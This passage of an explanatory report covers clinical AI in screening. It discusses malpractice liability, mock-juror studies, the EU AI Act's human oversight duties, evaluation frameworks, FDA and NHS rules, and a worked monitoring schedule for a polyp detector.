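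AI can also make a claim harder to prove. If the woman argues that the radiologist misused the software, she may need to show what it would have produced with proper use. That may be impossible if the developer has since replaced the version the radiologist used.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A radiologist who follows wrong advice from AI software may be accused of giving up her own judgement. If she rejects correct advice, a lawyer can point out that the software found the tumour and she ignored it. Leaving the software off may not protect her either, because the taskforce suggests that if an AI system is good at finding tumours, a radiologist could be negligent for not using it.

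Overriding the software is especially risky legally because lawsuits follow bad outcomes. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening mammograms, the software marked 1,000, of which 54 showed cancer. Radiologists have to dismiss the other 946 to avoid recalling healthy women. If they also dismiss 4 of the 54 correct marks, those 4 dismissals are the most likely to end in court. The jury would hear that a doctor dismissed a correct mark, and perhaps nothing about the 946 marks that doctors were right to dismiss.

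### Experiments with mock jurors

Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge such cases in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine describes the design. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. Everyone then answered one question, on whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) give these results for the brain bleed:

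| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found the bleed, but half of its positive results are false | 48.8% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| AI missed the bleed too, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | about 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. For lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour and 63.5% when it hadn't. The second figure is closest to the woman's case, and it suggests that the software's failure to flag anything would give her radiologist little protection.

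Error rates seem to help because jurors learn from them about the cases that never reach court. But drift can make those rates wrong. If the radiologist's lawyer quoted the developer's original figure, the jury would hear how reliable the software had been on the old machine.

A second experiment tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result affects how people judge a radiologist's error. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged a brain bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with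 the AI's result; in the other, she read it first without the result and then again with it. Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

The injury was the same in both versions, so participants seem to have rewarded visible effort. That gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read the images before they see the AI's output, which may also limit complacency. However, real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims settle without a trial. The experiments are good evidence that AI changes how people assign blame, but the percentages may not apply to real verdicts.

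### The first complaints and claims in the UK

The barrister Daniel Sokol wrote in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received claims naming AI as a possible factor, and that the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, had received referrals. NHS Resolution does not give the number of claims in its guidance. It calls AI in clinical practice "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report potential AI claims early.

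HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, reported that the General Medical Council (GMC) received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

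These numbers are tiny. The GMC assessed 13,465 concerns in 2025, so about 1 in 1,700 involved AI. But complaints are a poor measure of harm, since a patient may not know that software influenced a decision, and a missed cancer can take years to appear. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an American lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare, which allegedly used an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan. It concerns an insurer's decisions, so we can learn little from it about a radiologist who trusted a low score.

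### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the duty, which falls on the developer of a high-risk system, a category that includes many AI medical devices. The developer must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it performs unexpectedly
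- remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system

Hospitals also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and report the problem. In the woman's case, this would have required the hospital to act once it had signs of the drift.

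None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to drift, because software that becomes less accurate when a hospital buys a new machine hasn't itself changed and could stay exempt. A version that the developer redesigned to fix the problem might have to meet the full requirements.

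The duty may also shrink before it takes effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other EU product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, for those products. A separate proposal by the European Commission (2025) would amend the part of the Act that lists medical device law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a section of that list where most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, their oversight rules would have to come from medical device law.

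Hospitals and developers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the Act has said explicitly that they needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although hospitals control many of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. They fear that developers will simply add a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, given that a 20-hour course didn't fully protect physicians in Pakistan from a chatbot's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that developers may encourage users to override the software too often. In screening, that could mean more unnecessary recalls or more dismissed cancers.

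Requirements for human oversight will be difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a radiologist can override the software, but that doesn't show whether she would notice when she should.

### Oversight in name only

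The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, but here the human operator takes the harm and protects the technology's reputation. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) similarly argue that clinicians become "liability sinks" for AI.

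The argument is strong in the woman's case. The hospital chose the software, the machine and the number of mammograms the radiologist had to read, and the developer chose the threshold. The radiologist had to catch rare errors, which people do badly, and years with reliable software may have made her worse at it. If the radiologist takes all the blame, the hospital and developer have less reason to fix what went wrong. Janhonen and colleagues add that if no clinician could assess a recommendation in the time available, the software is really making the decision, even if its maker sells it as decision support.

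NHS radiologists don't usually pay negligence damages themselves, because NHS Resolution's schemes cover the claims. But they can face investigations that threaten their careers, and under GMC guidance doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, argues that they shouldn't automatically bear liability for a tool that someone else developed or supplied, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

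One argument for holding clinicians responsible is that it keeps them checking. If a radiologist could defend every miss by pointing to a low AI score, she would have less reason to search the images the software hadn't marked. Janhonen and colleagues list greater accountability among the ways to reduce complacency. Holding clinicians responsible also gives the patient an identifiable person who must explain the decision. Sánchez contrasts this with AI, where accountability is spread among developers, hospitals and users.

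This reply is convincing only for things the radiologist controls, such as whether she examines the whole image. The threat of a lawsuit can't help her detect drift from single images or restore a skill she has had no chance to practise. It would make sense to hold her responsible for how she read the mammogram, and the hospital and developer for the conditions in which she read it.

Over time, the *Bolam* test could leave nobody to blame, because it compares a doctor with other doctors. Readers in the NHS study missed about twice as many unmarked cancers with the software as they did alone. One expert witness might say that radiologists working alone would have seen the woman's tumour, while another could honestly say that many careful radiologists using the software would have missed it. If courts accept the second comparison, a miss that was once negligent becomes acceptable because the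 whole profession has become less vigilant. A judge could use *Bolitho* to reject that standard, or find that the hospital was negligent to organise the work in this way. Otherwise, the woman might have no claim in negligence, even though she would probably have been diagnosed correctly without the software.

### Records of agreement and override

A missed tumour is easy to point to afterwards, while a hospital's failure to notice drift is hidden in months of data. Good records would make it easier to blame the right party. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use, how staff considered its output and why they followed or overrode it, and to document how they monitor drift. In the woman's case, such records might contain any of the following:

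| Record | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| The radiologist marked the tumour, saw the low score and removed her mark | Radiologist |
| She had 15 seconds per mammogram because of the hospital's schedule | Hospital |
| The software marked 10% of mammograms before October and 6% afterwards, and nobody investigated | Hospital |
| Other hospitals had reported the same fall to the developer, which warned no one | Developer |

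Records can also reveal complacency before it harms someone. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a series of decisions may establish bias even though a single decision can't. Suppose radiologists record a first opinion before seeing the AI's output. In the first year, they note something suspicious on 200 mammograms that the software left unmarked, and they recall 120 of those women. In the third year, they note only 90 and recall 20. They may be searching less carefully and deferring to the software more often. To be sure, the hospital would have to compare these decisions with later cancers, because both numbers could also fall if the software had improved and was missing less.

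If radiologists have to write a reason only when they override the software, agreeing is quicker, and the form encourages automation bias. Clyde & Co advises that clinicians who use chatbots should also document why they agreed with the output. But an extra 30 seconds on each of 80 mammograms would add 40 minutes, so it would be more practical to log the radiologist's first opinion automatically and ask for a reason only when the final decision differs from it.

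Hospitals also need to keep the records long enough. The AI Act will require them to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months would have deleted the log of the woman's mammogram eight months before she found the lump.

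## How safety is assessed in stages, from approval to long-term monitoring

Researchers and regulators have proposed several schemes that spread safety checks over a tool's life, from tests on old data to monitoring after years of use. The early checks are the best developed. After launch, hospitals are responsible for most of the checks, and few rules specify what they should measure or when they should act. No one appears to have tested whether following any of these schemes prevents harm to patients.

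### Phases modelled on drug trials

A new drug goes through numbered phases, and each must succeed before the next begins. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapted this sequence to clinical AI.

| Phase | Drug | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Laboratory and animal tests | Study what clinicians need, check the data, build the model |
| 1 | Find a safe dose | Choose the threshold; test in simulated cases whether users understand the output |
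| 2 | Look for early benefit and side effects | Try the tool with its intended users in a medical setting |
| 3 | Large trial | Compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't |
| 4 | Surveillance after approval | Look for drift and unexpected harm |

In these terms, the first Epic sepsis model went almost directly from phase 1 to use in hundreds of hospitals. Lunde's finding that only three cleared devices had been evaluated on patient outcomes suggests that phase 3 rarely happens.

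You et al. (2025) proposed a similar scheme in *npj Digital Medicine* for health systems rather than developers. A hospital first checks safety by running the tool on past data, or on current patients without using the output in their care. It then tests efficacy in a small live trial under favourable conditions, compares the tool with ordinary care in wider use to test effectiveness, and finally monitors it. A hospital can do all of this with software it has bought, whereas much of Park's phase 0 is over before the hospital learns of the product.

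The comparison with drugs fails after launch, because a pill stays chemically the same from phase 3 to phase 4, while an update can change software overnight. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system that keeps learning may need to repeat several phases at once. They also want researchers to look for overtrust in phases 1 and 3, before users have had years of good experience with the tool. Their main example for phase 4 is drift in the algorithm, but a hospital that measured only drift would miss a decline in its clinicians' performance.

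Both papers propose a scheme, but neither reports testing it. Park and her co-authors all worked for IBM, which sold clinical AI at the time, though they recommended that developers not evaluate their own tools in the later phases.

*Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists other frameworks with three to seven phases, and *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability, and Ethical Principles*, a 2026 review, calls the field fragmented. The lack of decision rules is a more practical problem. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, another 2026 review, points out that existing frameworks don't specify when a worrying monitoring result should lead to a formal re-evaluation or a new trial. For example, if a clinic's detection rate falls from 35% to 31%, these frameworks give no rule for deciding whether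 to wait another quarter or switch the software off.

### DECIDE-AI and the first live patients

After a tool has been tested on old data and before it enters a large trial, a few clinicians use it on real patients for a short period. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published DECIDE-AI, a checklist for researchers writing up studies of this period, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

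Several of the items directly address the risks in the earlier cases. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, any changes they made during the study, and whether the results changed afterwards. They should describe the training users received, how often users departed from the system's recommendations and why, and how users' performance changed with experience. They should also list significant errors and say whether each one could be corrected and what appears to have caused it.

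The experts discussed how users' trust in the system changes with experience and affects decisions, but they left it out of the checklist because there was no accepted way to measure it. A study can therefore complete the checklist while reporting nothing about complacency except how often users agreed with the software. The experts dropped only two draft items after the first round of voting, both about costs, which they regarded as a separate subject.

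DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard, and Vasey and colleagues warned that following it doesn't show that a study's methods were sound. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* uses it as intended, to score how fully studies report what they did. But *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, used it to assess the quality of six studies. A study that tested 12 patients and had no plan for handling errors could score well if it reported both facts in full. Vasey and colleagues also said that the checklist's effect on reporting still had to be assessed.

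Small live studies can't reliably detect rare harms. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends a strict sequence for software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery: external tests, silent use, small live studies, and only then comparative trials and surveillance. If surgeons cut the bile duct, the injury they most want to avoid, in 3 of 1,000 operations, a live study of 200 patients is more likely than not to see no such injuries, even if the software does nothing to prevent them.

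### The 2026 futures framework

Ordinary monitoring finds problems that someone has decided to measure. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang et al., 2026) focuses on risks that develop before anyone decides to measure them, such as growing dependence on a tool or confusion about who supervises it. It sorts systems into three overlapping "horizons": present tools that a clinician supervises closely, tools that change often and take over some tasks, and systems that act with little supervision.

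The framework is for regulators, developers and hospital committees, which would use it before buying or launching a system and again after major changes. The review has five steps:

1. Describe the system, including how it is updated, how independently it acts and who is responsible for it.
2. Assign it to one or more horizons, according to how common such systems are, how closely people supervise them, how well existing rules fit and how easily anyone can observe the risks.
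3. Check it against six areas of risk: drift, unequal performance between groups of patients, opacity, autonomy, unclear liability and effects on the relationship between patients and clinicians. Consider how the safeguards would hold up if regulation became stricter or more fragmented.
4. Record what the hospital will monitor and when it will restrict or suspend the system.
5. Set minimum actions. Every system needs validation, monitoring, a human fallback and someone with authority to stop it. Those in the later horizons also need limits on autonomy, disclosure to patients and access to human review.

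For example, Yang and colleagues place a chatbot that tracks patients' symptoms between visits in the second horizon. A hospital using it would have to define when the chatbot should hand a patient over to a human and which patients should not use it.

The most useful part is probably the "accountability chain", a document listing who is responsible for local testing, routine monitoring, incident review, training and suspension. In the mammography example, a hospital with this document would know who was responsible for retesting the software when the new machine arrived.

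The framework is weaker on clinicians' skills. Yang and colleagues mention overreliance and want clinicians to learn how to supervise AI, but loss of skill isn't one of the six areas. The horizons are also ambiguous in the same way as Challen's three terms. The third is meant to be longer-term, but software in Utah already renews prescriptions without a doctor, so a committee would have to classify that software by its autonomy rather than by date.

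The paper acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework. It is based on published literature, without interviews with clinicians, patients or regulators, and its three examples are hypothetical. The paper suggests trying the framework on past incidents and with hospital committees. A simple first test would be to have two committees classify the same 20 tools independently. If they often disagreed about the horizon, the minimum actions would depend on who was on the committee.

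### What the American regulator covers

The schemes above are voluntary. The FDA has legal powers, but only over software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, software must, among other conditions, support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, so a polyp detector is still a device.

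The 2026 guidance is looser than the version it replaced. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it doesn't define. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the guidance doesn't strictly rule out risk scores either. The National Law Review reports that "time-critical" use also no longer makes software fail one of the conditions. Software for time-critical use might still fail the condition on independent review, because a doctor with two minutes to act can hardly check the reasoning.

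Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the guidance without seeking public comment and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

These changes could make useful products available sooner. They also make the hospital the first outside body to check some tools, and they rely on clinicians to review recommendations. Relying on clinicians seems optimistic, given how easily citations misled the physicians in Chanda's study.

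A company whose software counts as a medical device can agree future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first finalised in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*, 2024) and reissued in August 2025. The plan has to describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a polyp detector might plan to retrain it on images from new endoscopes, and to release the new version only if it found at least as many polyps as the current one on a fixed set of recordings. Some changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,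 2025).

Few authorised AI devices have such a plan, and a plan covers only changes the company makes, so it doesn't require anyone to react when a hospital's patients change or its endoscopists search less. Yang and colleagues add that these plans suit predictable changes better than the unexpected behaviour of systems built on large general-purpose models.

The FDA has begun to ask how AI devices perform in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) noted that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. It asked which measures hospitals and companies use after launch, what leads them to investigate further, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The request closed on 1 December 2025. These are the right questions, but the request was explicitly not guidance and imposed no duties.

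An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI could make monitoring after launch far more important. Under the proposal, a device would first take benchmark tests and then have to show that it works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that "shadow deployment", in which the tool runs without affecting care, could count towards the second stage. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This trade is reasonable only if someone reliably does the later monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

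### What hospitals are asked to do

In the United States, the main guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. In September 2025 they published recommendations in seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. The guidance recommends that hospitals test a tool before using it, monitor it more closely if it could do more harm, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to an outside body. It is voluntary, and when it was published, hospitals could ignore it without losing accreditation. Each hospital also decides what to measure and which results should trigger action.

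England has binding standards for health software in general. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what the organisation is doing about it. They must also approve a safety case, the written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The organisation must revisit the safety case when the product changes.

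For a polyp detector, one entry in the log might be "endoscopist stops searching when no box appears". A hospital could rate this as likely and serious, and name regular days without AI as the safeguard. The standards therefore allow entries for complacency and skill loss but don't require them. A safety officer who thinks only of software faults could produce a log that looks complete but includes neither.

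### How well the late stages work

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

That suggests many faults could have been found before launch. But the figure probably exaggerates how early faults appear, because many of the devices had been launched too recently for late recalls. Recalls are also a poor guide to gradual decline. Companies recall devices for faults they can identify, and a detector that works as designed while its users search less has no such fault. The low total, 6% of devices, is therefore only limited reassurance.

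Incident reports can also miss problems with clinical AI. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. The reporting system is also designed for events with a specific date, such as a wrong reading for a particular patient, so it is poorly suited to detecting a slow fall in accuracy.

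ECRI (2026), an American non-profit that investigates safety problems with medical products, expanded its reporting network in August to cover AI errors and called for more data on them. This may improve the quality of reports, but errors that nobody notices will still go unreported.

Many US hospitals test predictive models locally, but the practice is far from universal. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test. The surveys that Chang and colleagues analysed suggest that evaluation has since become more widespread, but they rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that ran a single test before launch could truthfully report that it evaluates its model. *Clinical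 AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, warns that writers often cite very different kinds of study as if they all supported the same claim about use in practice.

Independent evidence from many hospitals may become available. In December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on AI devices in US hospitals, publish the results on a website and test selected devices in its own laboratory. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so useful results are probably a long way off.

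### A schedule for one polyp detector

The following schedule is an untested illustration of how a hospital could turn these ideas into specific duties. The example hospital has six endoscopists who perform 2,400 colonoscopies a year. In the six months before launch, they found an adenoma in 35% of 1,200 patients.

| When | Measure | Trigger and action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Share of 200 known polyps that the software marks on recordings from the hospital's own endoscopes | More than 5 points below the maker's figure: don't launch until someone explains why | Clinical safety officer |
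| Before launch | Each endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and withdrawal time without AI | Records missing for any endoscopist: postpone the launch | Lead endoscopist |
| First six weeks | Crashes, false marks, and how often endoscopists switch the software off | Any crash that hides the image: stop using it the same day. Off in more than 20% of procedures: ask why | Endoscopy nurse manager |
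| Quarterly | ADR and withdrawal time with AI | ADR below 35%, or withdrawal a minute shorter: check the patients and equipment, then repeat the recordings test | Lead endoscopist |
| Yearly | ADR on randomly chosen days without AI | 4 points below the old rate: give everyone a video test without AI, and arrange practice if scores have fallen | Medical director |
| Yearly | Cancers found within three years of a clear colonoscopy | Any case: review whether the lesion was visible and whether the software marked it | Patient safety lead |
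| After an update or a new endoscope | The same 200 polyps | More than 5 points below the last result: restore the old version or switch it off | Clinical safety officer |

The quarterly trigger works well with 540 AI-assisted procedures per quarter. If the software raises the ADR to 40%, the measured rate will fall below 35% by chance in only about 1 quarter in 100. If the software adds nothing, the trigger has a 50% chance of going off each quarter and about a 94% chance of going off at least once in a year.

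Unassisted detection is harder to measure because, if the software is off on one day in ten, the hospital gets only 240 unassisted colonoscopies a year. A real fall of six points, as large as the one in Poland, would set off the yearly trigger about 73% of the time. With no real fall, the trigger would still give a false alarm about once in eight years. A stricter trigger of seven points would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss most six-point declines. The lower trigger is better here because the first response is only a video test, which takes each endoscopist about an hour.

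If AI helps as much as it did in the veterans' hospitals, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 12 fewer of those 240 patients on days without it. A hospital unwilling to accept this could use the video test alone, but that would measure only endoscopists' ability, not their everyday effort.

Each person in the last column also needs authority to act, because a nurse manager who has to wait for a committee, for example, can't stop using faulty software the same day. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's 2026 report on the FDA contract.

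### Can small hospitals afford it?

Smaller hospitals may not be able to do all this. As a rough guess, the schedule would take 100 hours of staff time per tool in the first year and 50 in each later year. At that later rate, a hospital with 20 such tools would need 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job, and many small hospitals have no statistician to do the work. Yang and colleagues concede that requirements of this kind could shut out community hospitals and small developers without making care much safer, and they don't claim to have solved the problem.

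The argument that hospitals shouldn't use tools they can't afford to monitor is persuasive for an unproven risk score. It is less persuasive for a polyp detector, because a small hospital that performs 600 colonoscopies a year might find adenomas in 30 more patients with the software than without it.

It would be better for hospitals to share the work. *UMD Computer Scientists Receive 2 Federal Awards* (Holland, 2026) describes a $750,000 FDA-funded project to build a platform for testing software that detects blood clots in the lungs. If 1,000 hospitals used the results, that would be $750 per hospital. Pooling data would also make declines easier to detect. Ten hospitals of the size in the example would together have 2,400 colonoscopies a year without AI, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of three points. They would need to use the same definitions, and the average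 could still hide a steep decline at one hospital.

Hospitals can also run fewer checks on tools that could do less harm. Yang and colleagues favour this but note that nobody has worked out exactly how to scale the requirements. For the polyp detector, a small hospital might keep the test before launch, the log of the first weeks and the quarterly ADR, which many endoscopy units already record. It could leave tests of each new version to the manufacturer or a shared laboratory, as long as its contract entitles it to see the results and refuse an update.

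Shared testing is more useful for checking the software than for checking the people who use it. A hospital with two endoscopists could learn from a national website that a new version misses flat polyps, but it would have to watch the two work without the software to find out whether they still search carefully.
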